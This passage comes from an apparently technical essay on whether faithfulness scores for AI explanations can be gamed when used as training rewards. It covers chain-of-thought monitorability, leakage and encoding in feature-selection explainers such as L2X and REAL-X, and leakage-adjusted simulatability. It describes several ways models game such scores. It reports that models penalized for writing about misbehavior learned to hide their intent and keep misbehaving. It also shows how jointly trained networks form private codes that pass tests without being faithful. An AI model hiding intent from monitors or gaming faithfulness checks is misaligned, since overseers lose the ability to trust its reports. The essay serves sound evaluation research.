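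"On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations" proposes CC-SHAP, which uses Shapley values to estimate how much each input token contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two patterns. The paper acknowledges that CC-SHAP, like existing tests, measures only self-consistency. An explanation could depend on the same input words as the answer and still misdescribe how those words affected the answer.

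Developers can test claims about which inputs mattered by changing those inputs, so the objection is weaker against these claims than against claims about how the model processed the inputs. An explainer trained on behavioral scores could learn to identify the right inputs while its claims about processing go unchecked.

### Evidence for "harder" and for "moved"

Advocates can concede that no score is completely safe and still argue that one that is harder to game is an improvement, since convincing prose alone won't earn a high causal score. Christiano and colleagues thought their penalties could at least make a bad reporter's job harder, though none worked in every case. Wang and Huang's result doesn't contradict this, because an explainer could neglect untested causes and still be more faithful overall than one trained on approval.

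The natural way to test whether a causal score is harder to game than human approval is to train the same explainer equally hard on each, then test both versions with interventions and simulators that neither reward used. If gaming has only moved to the causal score, that score will keep rising during training while results on the new tests stall or get worse. If the causal score is harder to game, results on the new tests should also improve, and by more than they do under approval training.

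Developers could also try to game the score deliberately. They could plant a known cause of a model's behavior, train an explainer to score as high as possible without mentioning it, and measure how high it scores and how much training that takes. They would have to repeat the experiment with stronger explainers, since a trick too difficult for a small model might be easy for a larger one.

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) provide some early evidence in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. They inserted either a random word or a biased hint, such as a teacher's opinion, into questions for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They used reinforcement learning to reward explanations that mentioned the insertion if and only if it had changed the model's decision. Half of the insertions had changed the decision, so always or never mentioning them would earn only half the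 reward. On test questions with random words, the correlation between an insertion's influence and its mention in the explanation reached 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen.

Cheah and colleagues looked for signs of gaming and found that the models' explanations became shorter, especially when they didn't mention the insertion. The team called this a "risk-averse" strategy, because a short explanation is less likely to mention something irrelevant. The models didn't copy noticeably more of the prompt to secure a match. Before training, the team recorded which insertions affected the models' decisions, and it didn't update those records afterward. They acknowledge that some of the improvement may have come from the models' decisions shifting toward what was recorded.

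The trained models did well on question sets they hadn't seen, with correlations of up to 0.691, but much less well on the other type of insertion. Llama reached only 0.178 on biased hints after training on random words. Training on hints didn't help it with random words, and Qwen showed no similar transfer. The models may have learned to satisfy a particular test, but a model that had learned a real but narrow skill would produce the same result. It would help to know whether training made the explanations worse on the untrained type of insertion. More frequent denials that hints had an influence would suggest that gaming had moved, while an unchanged rate would suggest a narrow skill.

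## The case for using faithfulness scores as tests and not as rewards

A developer can also accept causal scores as useful measurements and still keep them out of training. The main argument for this third view is that passing a test is evidence of faithfulness only if faithful explainers pass it more often than unfaithful ones, and training on the test can erase that difference.

Suppose half of a developer's candidate explainers are faithful. Faithful ones pass a causal test 90% of the time and unfaithful ones pass it 30% of the time. The odds that an explainer is faithful, given that it passed, are then

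$$\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{faithful})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{unfaithful})}\cdot\frac{P(\text{faithful})}{P(\text{unfaithful})}=\frac{0.9}{0.3}\cdot\frac{0.5}{0.5}=3,$$

or a 75% chance. If training teaches unfaithful explainers to pass 90% of the time too, the first ratio falls to 1, and a pass no longer changes the odds.

Training on the test may still have helped, for example by raising the share of faithful explainers from 50% to 90%. But the pass rate would be 90% whether or not it had helped, so the developer would need a different test to find out.

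### Training pressure on chains of thought

AI companies already face this choice with chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), written by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, recommends that developers use automated monitors to check this reasoning for signs of misbehavior. The paper points out that reinforcement learning usually rewards a reasoning model only for its final answer. The reasoning can therefore reveal things that the model would lose reward for showing in its answer, such as an intention to cheat.

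Korbak and colleagues warn that several kinds of training pressure could make a model's written reasoning harder to monitor. Developers might directly reward reasoning for being short, inoffensive or written in a certain style, which could make it a less accurate record of how the model reached its decision. Training answers to score well with a reward model may also change the reasoning indirectly, because the same weights partly produce both. Even using a monitor to find and fix flaws in training environments might, over several training runs, favor models with problematic reasoning that the monitor misses.

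When developers penalize a model for writing about misbehavior, it can learn to hide its intent and keep misbehaving, as OpenAI reported in *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025).

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out guidelines for the safety documentation that OpenAI thinks developers should be required to have before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that, under one guideline, automated graders, which score a model's work during training, should not have access to the model's step-by-step reasoning.

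Companies have found this rule hard to keep. OpenAI accidentally gave graders access to chains of thought in some of the training of its recent models, and Anthropic made the same mistake, according to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. The review mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, which included evidence that the accident had not damaged monitorability (how reliably a monitor can detect misbehavior). An investigation like this needs measures that were not part of the reward.

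Some of OpenAI's monitorability measures are causal scores. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) proposes three types of evaluation, one of which uses interventions. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026) releases some of the datasets and a way to filter out cases where random variation swamps the effect of an intervention. OpenAI evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

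Korbak and colleagues want developers to act on such scores, for example by going back to an earlier version of a model if monitorability drops during training. Selecting versions this way also optimizes for the score to some extent, though much less than thousands of training updates would. If ten versions are equally faithful and the score has random error, the highest score will on average be too high by about 1.5 standard deviations of that error. Retesting the selected version on new questions would correct for this.

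They also don't call for an absolute ban on training the reasoning. They think a developer could reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability in exchange for a dramatic improvement in alignment, and that unconditionally committing to preserve current chains of thought might rule out useful safety methods.

Their warning applies less clearly to explanations written for users. Approval training has already shaped those explanations, so a causal reward would compete with an existing pressure. On hard tasks, a model also needs its chain of thought as working memory, which forces some of the real reasoning into the text. An explanation written after the answer has no such role, so there is less to protect, although training the explanations could still affect the chain of thought through shared weights. The warning conflicts more directly with the work of Hase and Potts, who apply simulatability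 training to the chain of thought itself.

### Punishing content and paying for disclosure

Two very different rewards can count as "training on explanations". One punishes an explanation for what it contains, such as an admission of cheating. The other pays for accurate disclosure. Let $u=1$ if an intervention shows that a cue changed the answer, and $u=0$ otherwise. Let $m=1$ if the explanation says that the cue mattered. Simple versions of the two rewards are

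$$R_{\text{punish}}=-m,\qquad R_{\text{disclose}}=\mathbf{1}[m=u].$$

The explainer maximizes $R_{\text{punish}}$ by never mentioning the cue, even when the cue decided the answer. It maximizes $R_{\text{disclose}}$ by mentioning the cue exactly when the cue mattered. Honesty is still the best strategy under $R_{\text{disclose}}$ if the developer records the wrong value of $u$ in a random fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases, as long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half. An honest explainer then receives an average reward of $1-\varepsilon$, while one that always misreports receives $\varepsilon$.

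OpenAI's 2025 finding about hidden intent came from penalizing what models wrote, so it is not direct evidence against rewarding disclosure. OpenAI hoped that researchers would find ways to optimize chains of thought without this drawback. Still, rewarding disclosure can end up penalizing what models write in at least two ways.

First, the developer might use the disclosures to penalize the behavior. Suppose an honest admission of cheating earns a reward of $d$, but the developer then marks down the answer by $p$. Silence earns zero, so the model does better by staying silent whenever $p>d$. To avoid this, the developer has to make sure that admitting something never leaves a model with less reward than concealing it.

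The second problem is that the developer can't reliably score claims about causes it hasn't tested. If it treats every untested cause as absent, an explainer that truthfully names one loses reward, and it will learn to mention only the kinds of cause that appear in the tests. The shorter explanations that Cheah and colleagues observed may be a mild case of this, although their models could also have been leaving out irrelevant material. The developer could leave untested claims unscored, which would remove the penalty but wouldn't train the explainer to get those claims right.

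So the concern that training will teach concealment applies much less to a well-designed disclosure reward. But training on either reward makes its score less useful as independent evidence, and to the same extent, because an explainer will tend to do well on the score it was trained on.

### Training on some interventions and testing on others

Advocates of causal rewards reply that a test can detect an unfaithful explanation but can't fix it. If developers leave the score out of training, approval training still shapes the explanations. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that when a developer prompts an ordinary language model to reason aloud, its reasoning is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as any other output. Without training for faithfulness, Llama rarely reported using the math book, and simulators still made many errors with the explanations that Mayne and colleagues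 tested. Developers can prompt for more candor, but a prompt alone doesn't penalize the model for a false explanation.

A compromise is to train on some kinds of intervention and test on others. A developer might train an explainer by removing planted hints, then test it on pairs of similar real records or on changes to the target model's internal activations. This keeps some independent evidence of faithfulness while still using faithfulness scores to improve the explainer.

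The tests have to differ in kind from the training, because new questions may not be enough. Testing Cheah and colleagues' models only on new questions would not have shown how poorly the training carried over to the other type of insertion.

The tests should also have different blind spots from the training interventions. If both edit the prompt, for example, both will miss a false claim like the one about adding digits. Korbak and colleagues similarly recommend that safety monitoring use several layers whose failures are as uncorrelated as possible. Ideally the tests would also include causes that nobody planted.

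This approach has drawbacks. The explainer can't learn from any intervention that the developer saves for testing. The saved tests also lose their independence if the developer keeps adjusting the training until the explainer passes them, so the developer should leave some unused until the end. Publishing tests lets outsiders check a company's claims, but it also makes the tests more likely to end up in some model's training data.

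### Keeping people among the judges

A test that was never used in training can still mislead if only other language models make the predictions, because an explanation might help them predict the target's behavior without helping a human reader. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* provides some evidence of this gap.

Hong and Roth asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B yes-or-no questions that require unstated facts, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. The models explained their answers, either with step-by-step reasoning before the answer or with a justification after it. Hong and Roth then created seven sets of follow-up questions. Language models wrote three freely, and the other four used controlled edits based on the philosopher H. P. Grice's maxims of conversation, which concern being informative, truthful, relevant and clear.

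In the human study, 28 university student volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions about 50 original questions. They first saw only the original question, GPT-4's answer and the follow-up. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

| Follow-up question | Example of the change | Without explanation | With explanation |
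|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | Free choice | 56 | 54 |
| Written by GPT-4 | Free choice | 46 | 47 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | Free choice | 58 | 58 |
| Assumption reversed | "If there were no king of France but a president..." | 36 | 40 |
| Context added | "Given that this animal is a large wild tiger..." | 76 | 82 |
| Key term replaced | "car" becomes "sports car" | 76 | 80 |
| Quantifier changed | "all birds" becomes "some birds" | 82 | 84 |
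| All questions | | 61.4 | 63.4 |

Accuracy rose by only two points overall, while the volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. With 100 questions of each type, the standard error of the overall difference is about 2.6 points if the predictions are independent, so the accuracy gain could easily be chance. Practice could also have contributed, because the volunteers saw the explanations in the second phase. The increase in confidence is much harder to dismiss, and it is a bad sign because accuracy barely changed.

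An explanation might not help readers predict a model's answers if it doesn't indicate which of its reasons was decisive. GPT-4 said that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace the pins in a bowling alley, because they are awards with a different purpose and have the wrong shape and weight. When the follow-up asked about Oscars modified to match the pins, a reader still had to guess GPT-4's answer. In other cases, a persuasive detail led volunteers to abandon a correct prediction. One explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

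The language model judges appeared to benefit far more. Across all the explanations and question types, GPT-3.5 Turbo gained an average of 30 to 32 points and the stronger GPT-4.1 gained 15 to 16. However, these judges could decline to predict, which counted as an error, while the volunteers always had to guess. Much of the gain came from the judges declining less often. For example, when GPT-4 justified its answers afterward and also wrote the follow-ups, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy rose from 48.3% to 80.1%, but on the questions it chose to answer, accuracy rose only from 81.8% to 88.4%.

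This would matter a lot if a developer used the same score as a reward. An explainer could raise it by making the judge more willing to guess, without making its guesses much better. The model judges were also a poor substitute for people in this study. Hong and Roth report that on the questions the volunteers answered, the model judge's predictions matched people's about 60% of the time, while two coin flips would match half the time. Chen and colleagues found much closer agreement, but their annotators could avoid noisy forced guesses by saying that an explanation implied no answer.

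People can help judge explanations without rating how much they approve of them. The volunteers predicted what GPT-4 would do, and Hong and Roth checked those predictions against its actual answers, so being likable did not in itself raise an explanation's score. But this method needs many predictions. Reliably detecting a two-point gain would take roughly 9,200 independent predictions with explanations and as many without, at the usual 80% power and 5% significance level. A ten-point gain would take about 350 of each. A developer could collect that many for an occasional test of a finished explainer, but could hardly do so for every update during training.

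## Can an explanation score well by carrying the answer?

An explanation can help a reader predict the target model's output simply by revealing it. This is called label leakage, and it is the most direct way for an explainer to score well without being faithful. Researchers have studied it most closely in explainers that highlight parts of the input. Their leakage is often encoding, in which the choice of what to highlight reveals the answer regardless of what the highlighted parts contain.

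### A private code between two networks

L2X and INVASE, published in 2018 and 2019, are amortized explainers that each consist of two networks. A selector reads the whole input and picks a few features. A predictor sees only those features, with the others blanked out, and guesses the label. The label can come from the data or, if the aim is to explain a target model, from that model's output. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, write the objective that both networks maximize as

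$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim q_{\text{sel}}(s\mid x;\beta)}\left[\log q_{\text{pred}}(y\mid m(x,s);\theta)-\lambda R(s)\right].$$

Here $s$ marks each feature of the input $x$ as selected or not, $m(x,s)$ blanks out the unselected ones, and $\beta$ and $\theta$ are the parameters of the selector and the predictor. The first term is high when the predictor gives the correct label $y$ a high probability. The second penalizes selecting many features, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. INVASE penalizes each selected feature, while L2X fixes the number of selected features in advance.

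The intended solution is to select the features whose values determine the label, but the predictor can also see which features are blank. Because the two networks train together on the same reward, they can learn a code in which the position of a selected feature stands for a label.

Suppose the inputs are 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. The selector could recognize the digit and then select the pixel in the top row whose position matches it, such as pixel 3 for a 3 or pixel 7 for a 7. Those pixels are black in almost every image, so their values carry almost no information about the digit, but the predictor soon learns which digit each position stands for. It then gives the correct digit a probability of 1, for a reward of $\log 1-\lambda=-\lambda$. A selector that showed 30 pixels along the digit's strokes and got the predictor to a probability of 0.95 would earn $-0.05-30\lambda$,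 which is lower however small the per-pixel penalty $\lambda$ is.

Jethani and colleagues proved that this is the general result of joint training. If the input determines the label and there are no more classes than features, the best solution selects at most one feature. The proof compares the bits needed to identify the label with the bits a selection can transmit. Identifying one of ten digits takes $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits, and selecting at most one of 784 pixels can transmit 9.6 bits. If the label is uncertain, each selection can stand for a set of class probabilities instead, and there are 307,721 ways to select up to two pixels.

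L2X learned such a code in practice. When it selected one pixel per image, its predictor classified 96.0% of test images correctly, compared with 97.8% for a model that saw every pixel. To check what the selected pixels themselves revealed, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate predictor, EVAL-X, on random subsets of pixels, so it could not learn the code. The table shows accuracy on the digit images.

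| Method | How the predictor trained | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | With the selector | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | With the selector | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | With the selector | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | On random subsets | 93.8% | 86.7% |

With ten digits, 11.4% is close to chance. For each method, Jethani and colleagues used the smallest selection that kept accuracy within five points of the full model. This probably made the contrast sharper, because a working code needs very few pixels. But L2X could not have reached 96% accuracy from one pixel without some kind of code.

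### Training the predictor on random subsets

REAL-X, the remedy that Jethani and colleagues propose, trains its predictor in the same way as EVAL-X. Each feature has a 50% chance of being visible, independently of the input:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{r_i\sim\text{Bernoulli}(0.5)}\left[\log q_{\text{pred}}(y\mid m(x,r);\theta)\right].$$

The selector then maximizes the original objective against this predictor. The predictor was trained on masks chosen by coin flips, so a mask carried no information about the label, and the predictor does best by learning the label's true probabilities given the visible values. If the only visible value is one black pixel in the top row, it gives each of the ten digits a probability of about 0.1, and the code scores $\log 0.1-\lambda$, or about $-2.3-\lambda$. BASE-X, a control that shares REAL-X's optimizer and penalty but trains its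 two networks together, lost far more accuracy than REAL-X under EVAL-X. Joint training therefore seems to be the main cause of the encoding.

REAL-X had an advantage in this comparison because it trained on nearly the same score as EVAL-X. In a more independent test, two radiologists ranked the four methods' selections for 50 chest X-rays by whether they gave enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best, BASE-X, had 2.29. These rankings partly measure plausibility, but a radiologist can't use a code, so they are still useful evidence that REAL-X doesn't rely on one.

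Joint training can also omit a cause even when every feature it selects is genuine. In one artificial dataset with 11 features, the label depends on features 1 and 2 if feature 11 is negative, and on features 3 to 6 otherwise. If the selector picks features 1 and 2, the predictor can infer that feature 11 was negative. Selecting feature 11 as well would not improve accuracy and would add another $\lambda$ to the penalty. Jethani and colleagues call feature 11 a control flow feature and proved that joint training favors omitting such features when each branch uses a different set of features. Across three datasets of this kind, the jointly trained methods selected feature 11 in only 24% to 62% of cases, while REAL-X always selected it.

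This kind of omission could be serious in practice. Suppose a loan model scores applicants by income in one postcode and by savings in another. A jointly trained explainer could cite income for some applicants and savings for others without mentioning the postcode.

### Why random subsets are not enough

REAL-X's predictor cannot read a private code, but its selections can still reveal more than the selected values do. Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, define two kinds of leakage. Let $S$ be the selected features, $\bar S$ the rest, and $\zeta$ the selector. A selector has no label leakage if

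$$p(y\mid x_S)=p(y\mid x_S,\ \zeta\text{ chose }S),$$

so that knowing how the selection came about does not change the probability of any label. It has no feature leakage if

$$p(x_{\bar S}\mid x_S)=p(x_{\bar S}\mid x_S,\ \zeta\text{ chose }S),$$

so that the selection reveals nothing about the hidden values. Oosterhuis and colleagues proved that a selector avoids both if and only if the probability of choosing $S$ depends on nothing but the values in $S$. They say that no existing method, including REAL-X, meets this condition.

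One of their examples can show how REAL-X falls short. It has two independent features, each 0 or 1, and a label equal to their sum. Suppose the penalty is $\lambda=0.5$ per feature and the predictor has learned the true probabilities. The table gives the selector's reward for each choice, calculated directly.

| Features | Label | Show neither | Show one | Show both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (0, 0 or 1, 1) | 0 or 2 | −1.39 | −1.19 | −1.00 |
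| Different (0, 1 or 1, 0) | 1 | −0.69 | −1.19 | −1.00 |

The selector scores highest by showing both features when they are equal and neither when they differ. An empty explanation then means the label is certainly 1, although REAL-X's predictor assigns 1 a probability of only 50% when given no features. This selector scores −0.85 on average. The best selector without leakage always shows both features and scores −1.00, so the objective favors the leak even though the predictor cannot exploit it. A person who used the explainer for a while could learn what an empty explanation means, but would not learn from it why the label is 1.

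The condition is very strict, though, and an explanation can break it without being misleading. If a selector reads a whole movie review and highlights only "superb", a reader can reasonably infer that the review doesn't also contain "terrible". This is leakage under these definitions, but people also expect it from a good summary.

Oosterhuis and colleagues' method, sequential unmasking without reversion, does meet the condition. It starts with every feature hidden. At each step, the selector chooses whether to stop or reveal more based only on the features already revealed, and it can never hide a feature again. This also deals with control flow, because a selector that shows income in one postcode and savings in another must reveal the postcode first. The drawback is that the first choice must follow the same probabilities for every input, since no features have been revealed yet. The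 selector can't use a whole image to locate the decisive part, so it may reveal several irrelevant features before a useful one.

To evaluate explanations, Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) define encoding through conditional dependence in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*. An explanation encodes if it predicts the label better than its visible values alone should allow. An explanation that doesn't encode must contain every informative input that went into producing it. The empty explanation in the example above fails this test because it shows neither of the two features the selector had to read to produce it.

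Puli and colleagues also proved that three existing scores, including EVAL-X, do not reliably rank explanations without encoding above those with it. This is consistent with EVAL-X having detected encoding in L2X, because L2X's code depended on a predictor trained alongside it. EVAL-X lacks that advantage when an explanation can leak the answer without such a predictor. They propose a score, STRIPE-X, that ranks the two kinds correctly, and used it to find encoding in a language model's explanations of movie-review sentiment. In a later version of their abstract, they report that the explanations encoded even when the prompt asked for ones that did not. Nobody had trained that model jointly with a predictor, so encoding can occur without being rewarded.

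### Replacing blanks with random values

Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, kept joint training but replaced hidden values with random draws from the data instead of blanks, so that the predictor can't easily tell which features the selector hid. They studied switch features, which matter only through the range they fall in, such as whether a temperature is above 20 degrees. If hidden features appear as blanks, a selector can hide the temperature on every warm day, and the predictor can learn that a blank means warm. Ellinson and colleagues proved that this trick always scores better than showing the temperature every day.

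For a switch that is positive half the time, the proof implies that a selector could miss it in 50% of cases without losing accuracy. In tests on artificial data, INVASE found the switch about 51% of the time and L2X about 58%, while Hide&Seek and REAL-X both had a median of 100%. Leakage explained almost all of INVASE's shortfall, since the share of relevant features it found rose from 83–90% to more than 99% when Ellinson and colleagues added the missing switches to its selections by hand.

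Hide&Seek's guarantee against leakage does not cover its implementation. According to Ellinson and colleagues, leakage is impossible if the method shows or replaces each feature completely and draws replacements from the distribution of hidden values given the visible ones. The version they built instead blends each real value with a random one and draws the random values for each feature separately. In credit card data, for example, a replaced monthly bill might look nothing like the bills before and after it, which would reveal the replacement. Ellinson and colleagues found no sign that their predictor learned to exploit this. Even when every pair of features had a correlation of 0.9, the method found the switch 99.4% of the time.

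The guarantee for the ideal version also seems to need the assumption that the selector's choices don't depend on the hidden values. Suppose one feature is a fair coin flip unrelated to a yes-or-no label. The selector shows the coin if it matches the label, with heads for yes, and otherwise hides it, and the method replaces a hidden coin with a new flip. The predictor then sees a matching coin $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=75\%$ of the time, so an irrelevant feature helps it guess the label. Because of the penalty, this code scores worse than showing a real feature that determines the label by itself, but it might score better than a faithful explanation that needs many features.

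### Explanations that argue for a given answer

The selectors above take only the input. SHAP, LIME and many other popular methods, including the amortized FastSHAP, also take a class and highlight the features that bear on it. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) calls these methods class-dependent and shows that they can leak by leaving out evidence against the class.

For example, a hospital discharge note might say that a patient "denies chest pain". Given the whole note, the patient has a 55% chance of readmission. If an explainer selects words that support readmission and leaves out "denies", the chance appears to be 80%. Jethani and colleagues proved that if a method that selects evidence for a particular class receives the true label, its top features can predict that label better than the entire input does. A class-independent method can't do this on average,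 because it computes its selection from the input, so the selection adds no information that the input doesn't already contain.

Developers can give the explanation method the model's predicted class instead of the true label. This prevents the explanation from leaking the true label on average, but the explanation can still make the prediction look more certain than it is. A chatbot that justifies an answer it has already given can easily do the same by mentioning only the points in the answer's favor.

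Jethani and colleagues recommend distribution-aware methods, which compare the probabilities of all the labels before and after hiding features. A reward for the apparent probability of readmission would favor the note without "denies", since 80% is higher than 55%. A distribution-aware score would instead penalize the gap. Using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, the penalty would be

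$$0.55\log\frac{0.55}{0.80}+0.45\log\frac{0.45}{0.20}\approx0.16,$$

compared with zero for a selection that preserves the 55%. For an explainer that writes prose, the equivalent would be to reward the simulator for matching the target model's uncertainty and not just its answer.

### Adjusting for leakage in text

An explanation in words can leak the answer by stating it, without using a code. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried to measure how much explanations help beyond giving away the answer. They trained a language model, T5, as a simulator to predict the target model's output from the input, the explanation, or both.

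They count an explanation as leaking if the simulator can predict the output from the explanation alone. For example $i$, let $k_i$ be 1 if the explanation leaks and 0 if it does not. The leakage-adjusted simulatability score, or LAS, is

$$\text{LAS}=\frac12\sum_{g\in\{0,1\}}\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\,k_i=g}\left(\mathbf{1}[\hat y_i\mid x_i,e_i]-\mathbf{1}[\hat y_i\mid x_i]\right),$$

where $n_g$ is the number of examples in group $g$. Each bracket is 1 if the simulator correctly predicts the output $\hat y_i$ from what follows the bar, and 0 otherwise. In other words, LAS is the improvement from seeing the explanation, averaged within each group and then across the two groups. The next table works through an invented set of 100 explanations.

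| | Leaking | Not leaking | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of explanations | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Correct from input alone | 56 (70%) | 14 (70%) | 70% |
| Correct from input and explanation | 80 (100%) | 11 (55%) | 91% |
| Change in percentage points | +30 | −15 | +21 |

The explanations appear to help by 21 points overall, but LAS is only $(30-15)/2=7.5$. LAS is lower because it gives more weight to the 20 explanations that did not leak the answer, and those made the simulator's predictions worse.

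Hase and colleagues found a real case like this in SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The simulator was right 93.7% of the time when given explanations from a model that wrote them without seeing its own answer, but LAS was −15.8. The explanations that did not leak the answer tended to mislead the simulator.

LAS can still be gamed because it does not subtract the benefit of leakage within the leaking group. Suppose an explainer in the invented example just stated the answer, such as "the answer is B", for 95 questions and wrote something irrelevant but harmless for the other five. If the simulator again started at 70% in both groups, its accuracy would rise by 30 points in the leaking group and stay the same in the other, for a LAS of 15. That is twice the score of the original explanations, even though these explanations give no reasons.

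The test for leakage can miss cases too. "The second option fits best" reveals the answer to anyone who can see the options, but a simulator given only the explanation can't identify the second option. To check the T5 simulator, three of the researchers took its place for 600 examples and found that 428 of the explanations leaked. T5 had missed 87 of those, or about 20%.

Hase and colleagues don't consider leakage a fault in itself. They estimated that human-written explanations leak about 97% of the time on SNLI and 85% on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. A good explanation often makes the answer obvious. But a reward for prediction can't separate such an explanation from one that only gives away the answer.

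Training an explainer on human approval may be no safer, since it could unintentionally increase leakage. Hase and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate explanations and found that the strongest predictor of a rating was whether the explanation leaked the answer. LAS had little relationship with the ratings.

### Training against leakage

Hase and colleagues also trained explainers to be simulatable while penalizing leakage. The explainer and the simulator trained together, and the explainer minimized

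$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac1N\sum_i\left(\alpha\log p(\hat y_i\mid x_i,e_i)-(1-\alpha)\log p(\hat y_i\mid e_i)\right),$$

where $p$ is the simulator's probability and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two goals. The first term rewards explanations that help a simulator that can see the input. The second penalizes those that reveal the answer on their own. The loss was one part of an objective that also covered doing the task and imitating human explanations.

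The table shows LAS before and after training with an approximate gradient, for explanations written with or without access to the model's answer.

| Dataset | Explainer sees the answer | LAS before | LAS after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | No | −15.83 | −10.08 |
| SNLI | Yes | 4.34 | 3.03 |
| CommonsenseQA | No | −7.07 | −6.32 |
| CommonsenseQA | Yes | −1.31 | 3.08 |

Only the improvement in the first row was statistically significant, and even there the explanations did more harm than good by this measure. Training reduced leakage in some cases, such as from 85.6% to 75.2% in the last row. Reinforcement learning was unstable and gave mixed results. The experiment shows that the method was hard to get working in 2020, but the models were small by current standards, so it doesn't show that the method can't work.

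Joint training is also a concern here, as it is for L2X, because an explainer and a simulator that learn together could develop their own meanings for words. The leakage penalty would discourage a code that the simulator can read without the input, but not one that requires the input. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that optimizing the pair may widen the gap between how the simulator and people understand an explanation. A simulator with fixed parameters can't adapt to the explainer, but the explainer could still learn which wordings work on it.

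### Predicting answers to changed inputs

An explanation scored by counterfactual simulatability could still carry the answers if the explainer can predict how the developer will change the question. These scores test the simulator on inputs that the target model has not yet answered when it gives the explanation, so "The answer is B" doesn't reveal what the model would answer to a changed question. But the explainer could list the answer to each version: "B as asked, A without the professor's opinion, B if the options are swapped."

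The bit count from the digit images gives a rough idea of how easy this would be. Applying it to edited inputs is an inference and not a published result. If there are $n$ possible edits and $K$ possible answers to each, a complete list needs at most

$$n\log_2 K\text{ bits}.$$

The answers to ten yes-or-no questions take only 10 bits. An explainer that highlights five words in a 50-word prompt can choose among 2,118,760 selections, enough to carry 21 bits, so its choice of words alone could encode all ten answers twice. An explainer that writes plain prose could list the answers in a sentence or two.

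Listing every answer becomes impractical when the set of edits is larger. If the developer can keep or remove each of 20 features, there are 1,048,576 possible inputs, and a list of yes-or-no answers could take about a million bits, which is too long for a readable explanation. The explainer would have to compress the answers, and a compact rule such as "declines anyone who earns less than $30,000" is much closer to an explanation of the model's behavior.

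However, the explainer only has to cover the edits that the developer is likely to test. Suppose its list covers a share $c$ of the tests, and the simulator gets the rest right with accuracy $a$. The expected accuracy is

$$c+(1-c)a.$$

With $a=0.7$ and 1,000 equally likely edits, listing the answers to 100 of them raises accuracy only from 70% to 73%. If those 100 edits make up 90% of the tests, accuracy reaches 97%. Making the tests hard to predict therefore matters more than having many of them.

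The planted-cue experiments of Ferreira and colleagues and of Cheah and colleagues are the extreme case, because the only edit to predict for each prompt is the removal of the cue. Carrying the answer is not clearly cheating here. "Without the hint, I would have said A" reveals the result of the test, but it is also a faithful report that the hint mattered. It would be a problem if the same information were hidden in the choice of words, where a simulator might pick it up and a person would not. A list of answers to specific edits, even if every entry is true, also doesn't help a reader predict the effect of an edit that isn't on it.

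A direct test would compare an explainer trained on a simulator's predictions with a control that only lists the target model's answers to the edits the control expects. Both would have the same word limit. The developer would finalize both sets of explanations before choosing the edits, and would include kinds of edit that did not appear in training. Another model would paraphrase the explanations to disrupt any code in their wording. Simulators from other model families, and some people, would then use the explanations to predict the target model's answers. If the trained explainer beats the control on the new kinds of edit, even after paraphrasing, its explanations contain more than a set of answers. If it does well only on familiar kinds of edit, it has probably learned to put the answers in its explanations. If paraphrasing removes most of its advantage, it has probably learned a code.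 To distinguish 73% accuracy from 80%, the developer would need about 570 independent predictions for each explainer, at 80% power and a 5% significance level.

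## Do deletion and perturbation scores reflect how the model treats real inputs?

A score based on deleting features can mislead even if the explanation leaks nothing. The developer measures what the target model does when parts of an input are missing, and most models were not trained on such inputs. An explainer trained on those measurements may learn how the model behaves on damaged inputs, which can differ from how it behaves on real ones.

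### Shapley values and their cost

Let $v(S)$ be the target model's output for a given class when only the features in the set $S$ are available. This is called the value function. How much a feature adds usually depends on which others are already present, so the Shapley value averages its contribution over all the possible cases. With $d$ features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\frac1d\sum_{S\not\ni i}\binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1}\left[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\right].$$

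Suppose a model has two features, A and B, and outputs 0.1 with neither, 0.5 with only A, 0.3 with only B and 0.9 with both. A adds 0.4 to the output if it is added before B and 0.6 if it is added after, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.5. B adds 0.2 if it is added before A and 0.4 if it is added after, so its value is 0.3. The two values sum to 0.8, the difference between the output with both features and the output with neither.

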